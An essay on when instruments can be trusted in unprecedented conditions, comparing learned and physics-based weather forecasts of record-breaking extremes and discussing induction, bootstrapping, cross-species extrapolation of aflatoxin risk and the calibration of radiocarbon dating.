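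A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, called an analysis, which meteorologists make by combining observations with a recent forecast. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion and heat to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture will change in each box over the next few minutes. It then repeats the calculation from each new state until it reaches the day being forecast. A leading example is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which uses boxes about 9 km wide.

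A learned forecast also starts from an analysis. If *x*(*t*) is the state of the atmosphere at time *t*, a typical learned model calculates

*x*(*t* + 6 hours) = *M*(*x*(*t*), *θ*),

where *M* is a neural network and *θ* stands for its adjustable numbers, which its makers have fitted to past cases of what the weather did next. To forecast five days ahead, the computer applies *M* 20 times, each time to its own last output. Nobody writes the laws of motion into *M*.

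Most of the past cases used to train learned weather models come from ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of the world's weather over recent decades. The Centre made ERA5 by combining old observations with a physics-based model, so the learned models depend partly on physics even if their formulas don't contain physical laws.

Physics-based forecasts should cope better than neural networks with unprecedented weather, because air follows the same laws at 45 °C as at 35 °C, whereas a network learns from examples that may stop at 40 °C. This fits Duede's account, in which scientists can trust theoretically mediated instruments wherever the principles behind them apply.

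But a physics-based model also contains approximations. Many clouds and gusts are much smaller than a 9 km box, so programmers add formulas for their average effect and tune the constants to get good results. Each formula is known to work only in a certain range of conditions. For example, stronger wind makes the sea rougher, which increases its drag on the air. Scientists had measured this drag directly only in fairly weak winds, and they extended the trend to hurricanes. In 2003 Mark Powell and colleagues analysed data from instruments dropped into tropical cyclones and found that the drag levels off above hurricane force, contrary to the formulas in many models. So even within one program, modellers understood the laws of motion much better than the drag in a hurricane.

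### A model that had no strong cyclones to learn from

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, deliberately created new conditions for FourCastNet, a learned weather model. They removed from its training data every atmospheric state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger cyclones have lower central pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above, and a quarter of the data in total. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter removed but the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times from different random starting points.

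They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The two versions whose training data included strong cyclones forecast the storms fairly well, though they underestimated their strength somewhat. The version trained without strong cyclones failed badly. In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day, and its pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. Every forecast from this version had Lee weakening at first, and none took the pressure below 980 hectopascals within five days. This version also predicted weakening when the researchers started its forecasts from storms that were already very strong.

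Its record in ordinary weather did not reveal this. It did as well as the other versions on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones, so a forecaster choosing between the versions by their usual scores would have had no reason to avoid it.

The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but they didn't help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently. Strong cyclones from another ocean were more useful. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the Western Pacific, the model still predicted that storms there would strengthen, and for three of the 13 storms it did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

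They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. In a tropical cyclone, above the lowest layer of air, the inward force from the pressure difference should roughly balance the outward forces from the air's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. The forecasts broke this law within about 200 km of the centre, and the version trained on all the data broke it about as badly as the one trained without strong cyclones. So a model can forecast strong storms fairly well while violating a law that real storms obey. This suggests that the second version failed on strong storms because it had no examples of them, though building in more physics might still have helped.

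The experiment covers one model, which the researchers chose partly because training it took little compute. The experiment also has no physics-based counterpart. A matching test would need a physics-based model whose makers had never studied a strong cyclone or tuned the model on one.

### Record heat, cold and wind in 2020

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for new conditions in real weather. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into cells up to about 28 km wide. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then listed every time the weather in 2020 went beyond these limits, and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can set records in many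 neighbouring cells.

The study compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Over all the weather of 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, though Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every range up to ten days. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if each model had a soft cap near the most extreme value in its training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

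Zhang and colleagues explain this much as a defender of process knowledge would, saying that learned models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas physical principles allow a model to extrapolate. They thought newer learned models, which predict a range of outcomes, would probably have similar trouble. In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, their co-author Erich Fischer calls the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

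### Why an ideal forecast looks too low on record days

Critics replied that the test was unfair to forecasts of the average. Models like GraphCast are trained to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes.

Suppose that, given everything anyone can know on Monday, Thursday's temperature in some town follows a bell curve with an average of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The town's record is 40 °C. An ideal forecast of the average is 38 °C, and over many such Thursdays its errors average to zero. But if we check it only on the 16% of Thursdays that break the record, when the temperature averages 41.1 °C, the forecast looks 3.1 degrees too low. On the 2.3% that pass 42 °C, it looks 4.7 degrees too low.

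The forecast is the same in each case, and only the choice of days has changed. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give a general proof. If *Z* is the outcome, *μ* its average given what the forecaster knows, and *u* a threshold that the outcome may or may not pass, then

E[*Z* | *Z* > *u*] > *μ*,

because the average on the left leaves out all the lower outcomes. Raising *u* can only increase the left side or leave it unchanged. An error that grows with the margin of the record is therefore what one would expect even from an ideal forecast of the average, so it isn't good evidence of a cap.

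Statisticians call a related problem the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicts a disaster every day looks accurate if people check the predictions only after disasters. To account for this, Zhang and colleagues also ran tests that counted false alarms, and one test limited to cases where both HRES and a learned model had predicted a record. HRES still did better in these tests.

The selection effect alone also doesn't explain why HRES did better than the learned models. HRES gives one simulated future instead of an average, but if that future were a random draw from the same bell curve, it would still be 38 °C on average and fall just as far short on record days. HRES must have had some other advantage, such as better information at short range, a tendency to predict extremes too often, or a more favourable way of measuring its errors.

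### Comparing the information in forecasts

A thermometer that always reads two degrees low is as informative as an accurate one to someone who knows about the error. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, apply this idea to forecasts. They turn each model's forecasts into sets of probabilities, based on the weather that followed its lower and higher forecasts. They then score these probabilities whether or not a record was broken, but count only the part of each forecast that concerns values beyond the record.

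GraphCast did better than HRES on monthly records for temperature, wind, pressure and rain in the weather of 2020, at every forecast range tested. So its forecasts contained more information about records than those of HRES, even if the values they predicted were too mild.

That result shows potential performance, because Biegert and colleagues derived the conversion from the same 2020 weather on which they scored it. When they derived it from 2018 and 2019 instead, for Pangu-Weather and HRES, the ranking mostly held for the hottest and coldest 1% of values, but the conversion generally lost more of its benefit at more extreme thresholds. A correction learned from past weather is also an instrument, and it may be used outside the conditions it was learned from. They also report a parallel study of records in 2022, in which all the models started from the same analyses. HRES did best at short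 ranges in that study but had no consistent lead at longer ones.

### Learned ensembles and heat records

Forecasting services usually run an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states or calculations, and treat the share that predict a record as the probability of one. Newer learned models can produce ensembles too, and several groups published tests of them in October 2026.

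*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts of 2022 land temperatures up to five days ahead. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was made, 39 to 45% of record-breaking high temperatures were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 11 to 21% for GenCast and 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every physics-based forecast made 12 or 36 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near it.

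A simple statistical correction also helped the physics-based ensemble a great deal. Wessel and colleagues fitted the correction to the ensemble's errors from 2018 and 2019, which reduced the share of records that exceeded every member's forecast to between 9 and 16%. But the corrected ensemble predicted too many records, and its probabilities were still less accurate overall than those of the learned models. When predicting three days ahead whether a record would be broken, it improved on the uncorrected ensemble by 14% on a standard measure of error, compared with 21% for GenCast and 24% for WeatherNext 2.

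### Going further beyond the record

Beating a record by a tenth of a degree is hardly a new condition. Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore moved the threshold further and further past the record, in units of how much the most extreme value for that place and month usually varies from year to year. They compared four learned ensembles with the European Centre's ensemble over land in 2022, at ranges of two to ten days. Their main score for heat was

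∫ [*F*(*z*) − 1{*x* ≤ *z*}]² d*z*, for *z* from the threshold upwards,

where *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the temperature is at most *z*, and the second term is 1 if the actual temperature *x* was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better. The score penalises forecasts that give a record too little probability when it happens and too much when it doesn't.

In two-day forecasts of heat, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based one at the record and 55 to 62% better two units beyond it. If the learned models were capped near the old record, we would expect their lead to shrink beyond it. For cold, they scored 34 to 41% better at the record and 20 to 42% better two units beyond it.

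The results for wind were less favourable to the learned ensembles. Two days ahead and at the record, three of them were 16 to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two units beyond the record, two of those three had fallen about 5% behind the physics-based ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen kept its lead throughout.

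The heat figure also needs some care, because only 28 cases in the whole year went two units beyond the record, and neighbouring cells may have counted the same heatwave more than once. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat this extreme about eight times as often as it occurred, so the learned ensembles gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse by a score that covers the whole range of temperatures. The evidence for cold is more direct, because all four learned ensembles also did better on the extreme cold that did occur.

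### Which estimate of the weather counts as correct

Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers compare forecasts with an analysis or a reconstruction. ERA5, a reconstruction, comes from an older version of the European Centre's model with cells about 31 km wide, while the Centre's operational analysis comes from a newer version with cells about 9 km wide. The two often differ on which temperatures were records. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

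In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues had checked the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis, so each had the reference closest to its own origins. They also ran a test in which all the models shared the operational analysis, and HRES still won. Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to the 2020 forecasts and changed only the reference, keeping the forecasts and the list of records fixed. The typical errors on records at two days were:

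| Forecast | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against the operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, HRES is the worst of the four models when judged against one reference and the best against the other. For wind, it is the best against both, so its advantage there is less likely to come from the choice of reference. But this advantage depends partly on selecting the cases by outcome. Where HRES and a learned model had both predicted a wind record, the learned model was closer to ERA5.

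The heat results for ensembles were sturdier but also depended on the reference. Three of the four learned ensembles in *Beyond the record* generally lost their lead at the record itself when the researchers switched to the operational analysis, although they mostly regained it further out. Wessel and colleagues found mixed results when they switched the other way, to ERA5. They then used readings from 5,778 weather stations. Of the heat records at these stations, 62 to 63% were above every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 50 to 52% for the learned ones. This is probably the best evidence for the learned ensembles, since a station's thermometer doesn't share the quirks of either reference. (Both references do use station readings among their inputs.)

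### A test on 178 cyclones

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested learned ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025. They used a computer program to find each storm in every forecast, then compared its predicted positions with its actual ones. They could score 41 of the 2025 storms this way. For about 90% of them, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the European Centre's ensemble did. GenCast did so for 78%.

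Both learned models underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium ranges, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the operational analysis. One possible reason is that the learned models picked up this error from their ERA5 training examples, in which winds are also too weak. Their storms resembled those in ERA5, even though their makers had later adjusted the models using the operational analysis.

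The findings about tracks don't hold for every comparison. Chalumeau and colleagues mention another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted tracks better than the learned ensembles tested. The results for the 178 cyclones also don't refute the FourCastNet experiment, because nobody had removed strong storms from the training data of the models tested on those cyclones.

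### Local records and worldwide experience

In July 2022 the temperature in Britain reached 40 °C for the first time, but a global model's training data include many days of 40 °C in Spain, Iraq and Australia. If the model's rule works much the same way from place to place, a record for London may be well within the model's domain.

FourCastNet could learn from strong cyclones in one ocean to forecast those in another. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rain well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions. Learned models may therefore do well on events that break local records and still fail on weather unlike anything in their training data.

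A storm can also be unfamiliar because of its path, even if it breaks no temperature or wind record. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse than they did on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

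This is the earlier problem of deciding which past uses resemble the next one. A temperature of 40 °C in Spain is a good precedent for 40 °C in London only if the same processes produce both. The storms outside the tropics show that a matching number isn't enough. Because meteorologists knew how each kind of storm gets its energy, they could explain why those storms didn't help.

### What this means for the three views

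The evidence that users need process knowledge is mixed. Reasoning from mechanism correctly suggests that a network may fail on storms far stronger than any in its training data. But the same reasoning led Zhang and colleagues to expect trouble from learned ensembles, which then mostly did better on record heat than the physics-based ensemble. The laws of motion still hold in a heatwave, but this doesn't guarantee that a program combining them with tuned formulas will be more accurate than other models.

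Process knowledge was more useful in judging the tests. Because the critics knew how GraphCast's makers had trained it, they realised that its mild forecasts might be averages. They could know how it was trained without knowing what rule the network had learned.

Defenders of track records can point out that forecasts settled the question for heat in 2022, where argument from mechanism could not. But the existing record in ordinary weather would not have been enough. It could not distinguish the versions of FourCastNet that would fail on strong cyclones from those that wouldn't, and although GraphCast had a better record than HRES, this did not show how either would do in record-breaking weather. Researchers had to run new tests outside that record, and the results apply only to the conditions tested. The two October studies of record-breaking weather cover a single year, and the same ranking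 may not hold for much more extreme heat or for weather with no precedent anywhere.

Agreement between learned models is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhang and colleagues found that the three they tested tended to go wrong on the same events, possibly because all three were trained on ERA5. A physics-based forecast is a better check, though not a fully independent one, since the learned models start from analyses made with physics-based models. Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to run both kinds of model.

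Learned and physics-based models can also do different parts of one job. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, estimated how often very rare heatwaves occur in a simple physics-based climate model. A learned model trained on 100 years of the climate model's output gave wrong answers on its own, even for heatwaves that come about once a decade. So they used the learned model only to guess which physics-based simulations were heading for a heatwave. They copied those simulations, stopped some of the others and corrected the probabilities for this selection. With 400 simulations at a time, their estimates matched the climate model's own frequencies for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, the limit of what they could check. The frequencies in the real climate may differ.

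## Is knowledge of a mechanism just another track record?

Meteorologists trust the laws of motion in an unprecedented heatwave because air has followed those laws in every test so far, which is also a record of past success. Similarly, a traveller puts away his mercury thermometer near −38 °F because mercury freezes there, and people know this only because mercury has frozen there every time anyone has checked.

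One objection to the view that users need process knowledge is that this knowledge also rests on induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. If a thermometer's record can't justify trusting it in new conditions, then past observations of mercury can't justify trusting our theory of mercury in new conditions either. And if those observations can justify trusting the theory, it's hard to see why the thermometer's own record isn't enough. On this objection, process knowledge only replaces induction about the thermometer with induction about mercury. A deeper theory of why mercury freezes would also rest on induction, so it would need another theory behind it, and so on without end.

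Process knowledge does come from observation, as the objection says, but that doesn't make all observations equally good evidence about an instrument's next use.

### Evidence that tracks its conclusion

Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, treats instruments and laws alike in order to defend track records. He argues that to call an instrument reliable is to propose the physical hypothesis that its output correlates with the state of the world. If people can learn by induction that metals expand when heated, he reasons, they can learn by induction that thermometers work.

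But Lipton doesn't think every record is worth the same. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick and says that good evidence tracks its conclusion, meaning roughly that people would not have drawn the conclusion if it had been false. Certain spots in the mouth are good evidence of measles because a patient without measles wouldn't have them. He admits that this is too simple as it stands, since a strong induction can occasionally have a false conclusion.

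By this standard, a lifetime of checked readings in Naples is strong evidence that a thermometer works there, because the checks would have exposed a fault. Those readings are not evidence of whether mercury freezes in Siberia, but a lump of solid mercury in a broken bulb is excellent evidence that it does. The objector can call both the readings and the lump records, since both are past observations, but only the lump is evidence about what happens to mercury in Siberia.

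### Norton's material theory

John Norton explains such differences by facts about the subject matter. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two inferences of the same form: some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all bismuth does; and some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all wax does. Chemists rely on the first after measuring a few samples, but the second is very weak.

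The reason is that samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Some elements, such as sulphur, are exceptions because they come in forms with different melting points. Norton concludes that no universal rule separates good inductions from bad ones. Facts about the particular subject justify each induction, but only within a limited domain.

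Mercury is an element, so a few samples frozen at Hudson Bay are good evidence about mercury in Siberia. Thermometers, like waxes, vary in composition. Some contain mercury and others alcohol, and their tubes are made of several kinds of glass. Moving the induction from thermometers to mercury therefore makes it much stronger.

Norton's theory gives less support to the view that users must know how an instrument works. He holds that the facts that license an induction justify it "whether the inducing scientist is aware of them or not". A process reliabilist could agree, having much the same view of reliable processes. But Norton (2014) accepts in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* that anyone who wants to be sure an induction is sound must know the facts behind it. People learn those facts by further inductions, so the regress starts again.

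Several philosophers, including Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, argue that if we trace the facts back far enough, we should reach bare observations, which on Norton's own theory license no inferences by themselves. Thomas Kelly asks what general fact could have licensed a person's first induction.

Norton replies that scientific claims support one another like the stones in an arch, whereas his critics picture a tower in which each stone rests only on those below it. For example, astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's law of gravity implies that planets move in ellipses. But Newton had also argued from the shape of planetary orbits to the law. Because claims depend on one another in this way, scientists start with provisional hypotheses and find support for them later. Norton also doubts that there was ever a first induction, or that anyone can describe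 an observation without already knowing some general facts.

Beliefs that support one another can also be false. Norton (2021), in *The Problem of Induction*, says that circles of support do harm only if they lead to contradictions or leave the answer undetermined, and that scientists routinely fix both problems. This seems to understate the risk of small circles. Gmelin trusted his thermometer's extreme readings because he thought mercury stayed liquid in such cold. He thought this partly because an acquaintance's barometer had worked on days when the thermometer read even lower. The two beliefs supported each other without contradiction, but both were wrong.

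Observations from outside the circle exposed the mistake. Braun broke open a bulb, and Cavendish knew how water, tin and lead behave when they freeze. Norton could fairly reply that he means mature sciences, where each belief has many such connections. In that case, the number and variety of the connections matter a great deal, and a person relying on an instrument needs to ask how many there are.

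### Why a law may have wider support than an instrument

A theory of how an instrument works lets people use records from other instruments. Suppose that nobody has ever used a new five-part instrument in severe cold, but each part has worked in 10,000 uses in such cold, inside other instruments, without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3/*n* rule becomes 4.6/*n*, so we can be 99% confident that a given part fails in less than 4.6/10,000 of uses, or 0.046%. The limits for the five parts add up to 0.23%, and we can be at least 95% confident that all five limits are correct.

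This sum assumes that the parts behave in the new instrument as they did in the old ones, and that the instrument fails only if a part does. Ariane 5, which reused Ariane 4's reference system, shows how bad the results can be when that assumption is wrong.

Laws can also guide people before any record exists. Cavendish designed his apparatus on the assumption that mercury would freeze as other liquids do. He could not have worked out that design from the readings of Hutchins's thermometers, however many he had.

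Process knowledge is indeed a track record, but usually a much broader one, which may include the conditions the instrument is about to enter. Even a broad record can leave out the relevant conditions, though. Before 1759, people had handled mercury in barometers and laboratories all over Europe and had always found it liquid, because none of those places was cold enough to freeze it.

Knowledge of a mechanism may also show where in a long record the failures will come. Norton (2026), in *Applications of small-e empiricism*, calculates that a 20-year-old American man who infers every day that he won't die that day will, on average, be right 20,318 times and wrong once. Norton's point is that a fallible inference can still be very good. But someone who knew only the running total would be just as confident in the inference when the man is 95 as when he is 25, while someone who knows how people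 age would be less confident when he is 95.

Sometimes a record has to correct a theory instead. *Replicability of Experiment*, a chapter of Norton's 2021 book on the material theory, recounts how Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked stomach ulcers to a bacterium in the early 1980s, using biopsies from 100 patients. *The Lancet*, a medical journal, couldn't find reviewers who believed them, because bacteria do badly in acid and the stomach is highly acidic. The journal published the paper after another laboratory repeated the work and got similar results. The repetition ruled out a mistake peculiar to Marshall and Warren's laboratory, though it couldn't have ruled out one that every laboratory shared.

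### Bootstrapping

Circular support can involve just one instrument. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described Roxanne, who believes whatever her car's petrol gauge shows. The gauge is reliable, but she has no idea whether it is. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge is right this time. After many such inferences, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

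Her conclusion is true, but she isn't justified in drawing it, because she has never looked in the tank. Vogel meant the story as an objection to process reliabilism, under which every step seems justified. Reading a reliable gauge, seeing where the needle points and generalising from many successes are all reliable processes. In 2002 the philosopher Stewart Cohen argued that the problem, known as bootstrapping, affects any theory on which people can learn from a source before they know it is reliable.

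Lipton calls the same mistake "self-certification", and his idea of tracking explains what is wrong with it. Roxanne would have counted just as many successes if the gauge had been faulty. By Bayes's theorem, since the gauge is certain to agree with itself whether or not it is reliable, the agreement doesn't change the odds that it is reliable.

Checking the tank with a dipstick is different. Suppose a good gauge agrees with the stick 95% of the time and a bad one 30%. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the gauge is good by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. Ten agreements multiply them by about 100,000 if the checks are independent.

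An instrument's years of use count as a track record only if someone has checked which outputs were right. If a hospital has taken 10,000 oximeter readings but checked only 100 of them against blood tests, its record covers 100 cases.

An instrument's readings can still reveal that something is wrong with it, as Hellant's readings did when they went down in the sun, but they can't show on their own that it is right.

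The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we can't use past experience to show that past experience is a good guide, since this would assume the point in question. His argument raises the worry that all induction is in Roxanne's position. Lipton thinks the two cases differ, because people who make predictions usually check whether they come true, and they could have found that most did not. This won't persuade anyone who refuses to use induction at all. But a person who already relies on induction can learn something from how well it has worked, whereas Roxanne learns nothing from her gauge.

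### The extrapolator's circle

Even a properly checked record helps with a new case only if the new case is like the old ones. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews *Across the Boundaries*, a book by the philosopher Daniel Steel about how scientists decide whether cases are alike. Steel's main example is giving a substance to rats to test whether it causes cancer in people.

The simplest policy is to assume that what holds for rats holds for people unless there is a reason to think otherwise. But this makes the inference easier for those who know less about either species, because they will have fewer such reasons. Magnus made a similar objection to the Galilean strategy, the argument that an instrument that works where people can check it also works slightly beyond that range.

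A more careful scientist would first check that the substance acts the same way in both species. But if she already knew in detail how it acts in people, she wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Knowing that the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter seems to require the knowledge she hoped to get from the old ones. Someone taking a thermometer to Siberia or a learned model to a new hospital faces the same difficulty.

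Steel answers that the researcher doesn't need to compare everything. In his method, comparative process tracing, she first works out the stages of the process in the animal. She then compares animals and people only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that would change the result. If any difference at stages B and C would show up at a later stage, D, and she finds the same thing at D in both species, she doesn't need to examine B and C.

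### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and humans

Aflatoxins are poisons produced by moulds that grow on crops such as peanuts and maize. Scientists had long known that aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but had found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxins get more cancer than others, but something else about those people might have explained this, and nobody could ethically run a trial. So researchers needed to know whether humans respond to aflatoxins more like rats or mice.

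They looked at metabolism, because how a body breaks down a chemical often determines whether the chemical causes cancer. As Trott reports from Steel's book, this breakdown has two phases:

| Stage | Rats | Mice | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of metabolism | Similar to the others | Similar, but faster | Similar to the others |
| Second phase, which can make the poison harmless | Not very effective | Extremely effective | Not very effective |
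| Cancer from aflatoxin | Yes | Not found | The question |

The second phase, in which humans resemble rats, explains why mice aren't in the greatest danger. A researcher who compared only the first phase might have expected them to be.

Evidence from the later stages supported the same conclusion. In rat liver cells, a product of the first phase attaches to DNA at guanine bases. Cells in which this happens have unusually many mutations that change a guanine–cytosine pair into an adenine–thymine pair. Researchers found the same type of mutation in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They also found it in active cancer genes of rats given aflatoxin, but not in rats that hadn't received it.

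None of this required anyone to know already whether aflatoxin causes cancer in people, so the researchers escaped the circle. Human cells also had more of the damaged DNA than rat cells did, which suggests that the danger to people is at least as great. But as Trott points out, the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, which may account for some of the difference.

Steel's method still depends on a track record, but it is a record of where species tend to differ, which scientists can build up from many chemicals. Researchers examined metabolism because it had explained why species responded differently to other chemicals. If humans had some unknown way of repairing the damage at a later stage, a comparison of metabolism would have missed it.

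The same approach works for instruments whose stages people can list. A thermometer has glass, mercury and a scale, and the mercury is the most likely to behave differently in great cold. Anyone can test that with a little mercury and a freezing mixture, without going to Siberia. For a pulse oximeter, the stage to compare is the passage of light through the skin. The method is harder to apply to a learned model because its makers often can't say what its stages are.

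Another difficulty arises when people act on what they have learned. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first even the poorest villagers, who lived on wages, were better off. But the landowners now had to harvest quickly so that they could plant again, and they found it better to rent machines than to hire people. Wages fell, and the landowners had less reason to keep their workers loyal with feasts and bonuses. An accurate study of the village before the project could have been a poor guide afterwards, because the project changed the relations that the study described.

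### Radiocarbon dating

Radiocarbon dating is an instrument whose inventors knew a great deal about how it worked, and one of their assumptions was wrong. Cosmic rays turn some of the nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. As Norton, in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, explains, plants take in carbon-14 along with ordinary carbon, at a ratio of roughly one atom to a trillion. Once the plant has stopped taking in carbon, the carbon-14 decays, and half of it is gone after about 5,730 years. If *A*₀ is the radioactivity of the carbon when the plant took it in, *A* its radioactivity now and *T* the half-life, the age is

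(*T* / ln 2) × ln(*A*₀ / *A*).

A laboratory can measure *A* and physicists can measure *T*, but nobody can go back and measure *A*₀. The chemist Willard Libby and his colleagues in Chicago assumed that the air had always contained the same proportion of carbon-14, which would make *A*₀ the same for ancient and modern wood.

They didn't simply take this on trust. Arnold and Libby (1949), in *Age Determinations by Radiocarbon Content*, tested wood whose age historians or tree rings had already established:

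| Sample | Known age in years | Age from carbon-14 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas fir, Arizona | 1,372 ± 50 | 1,100 ± 150 |
| Egyptian coffin | 2,149 ± 150 | 2,300 ± 450 |
| Palace floor, Syria | 2,624 ± 50 | 2,600 ± 150 |
| Giant sequoia, California | 2,928 ± 52 | 3,005 ± 165 |
| Egyptian funeral boat | 3,792 ± 50 | 3,700 ± 400 |
| Tombs of Zoser and Sneferu, Egypt | 4,600 ± 75 | 4,750 ± 250 |

The agreement looks good, and Arnold and Libby concluded that their assumptions were "probably justified" for wood up to 4,600 years old. They also reasoned that because the carbon-14 in the air at that time had built up over many earlier millennia, the intensity of cosmic rays must have been constant to within about 10% for up to 20,000 years. They thought shorter variations would average out.

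The test was weaker than it looked. Jull, Pearson and colleagues remeasured wood from Zoser's tomb at four laboratories for *Radiocarbon Dating and Intercomparison of Some Early Historical Radiocarbon Samples* (2018). The standard calculation gives the wood an uncorrected age of about 4,150 years, some 500 years less than its known age of about 4,650. Roughly 120 years of this gap arise because the calculation still uses an early half-life of 5,568 years, which is too short. The other nearly 400 years arise because the air contained around 5% more carbon-14 when the tree was growing than Libby assumed.

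In 1949 the error stayed hidden partly by luck. Jull and colleagues conclude that the early measurements of Sneferu's wood were wrong, probably because the counting equipment was so difficult to use. They made the wood look too old, which hid that the assumption made it look too young. Even equipment that worked properly, with the same margin of error, might not have revealed the problem. With the half-life used in 1949, the correct result for the two tombs would have been about 4,250 ± 250 years, and Arnold and Libby could easily have accepted that as agreement with 4,600. In Lipton's terms, their evidence didn't track the conclusion, because they would probably have drawn it either way.

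### What tree rings revealed

Tree rings provided a much better check, because counting them doesn't depend on carbon-14 and a laboratory can test wood from almost any year. *Evolution of Radiocarbon Calibration* (Reimer, 2021) credits the Dutch physicist Hessel de Vries with the first convincing evidence that Libby's assumption was false. In 1958 de Vries showed that the proportion of carbon-14 in the air had varied by up to 1% over the previous 400 years, enough to shift a date by about 80 years. Two years later, three laboratories found variations of 1.5% in sequoia rings going back to AD 659. These variations lasted only a century or two, so short variations did not average out completely.

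The errors are larger for older samples. In the late 1960s the chemist Hans Suess used bristlecone pines from the American West to extend the comparison back to 4100 BC and then to 5400 BC. Modern corrections go far beyond tree rings, and Norton notes that over their whole range, uncorrected ages can be as much as 20% too low.

Scientists later worked out why. Changes in the Earth's magnetic field and in the solar wind affect how many cosmic rays reach the atmosphere, and changes in ocean circulation also alter the amount of carbon-14 in the air. Libby was right about radioactive decay, but his account of the carbon-14 supply left out these influences, and knowing more about decay wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

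Knowing the causes isn't enough to calculate the correction either. In 1966 Suess and Minze Stuiver wrote that the relation between radiocarbon ages and true ages "cannot be determined theoretically", and that researchers had to measure it in samples of known age. Laboratories therefore still calculate a "radiocarbon age" as if the air had never changed, using the old half-life. They look up that age on a calibration curve, which shows the radiocarbon ages of samples from known years. The curve's samples went through the same calculation, so the error in the half-life cancels out. After correction, two pieces of wood from Zoser's tomb date to 2858–2679 BC and 2855–2642 BC, which fits the historians' estimate of about 2700 BC.

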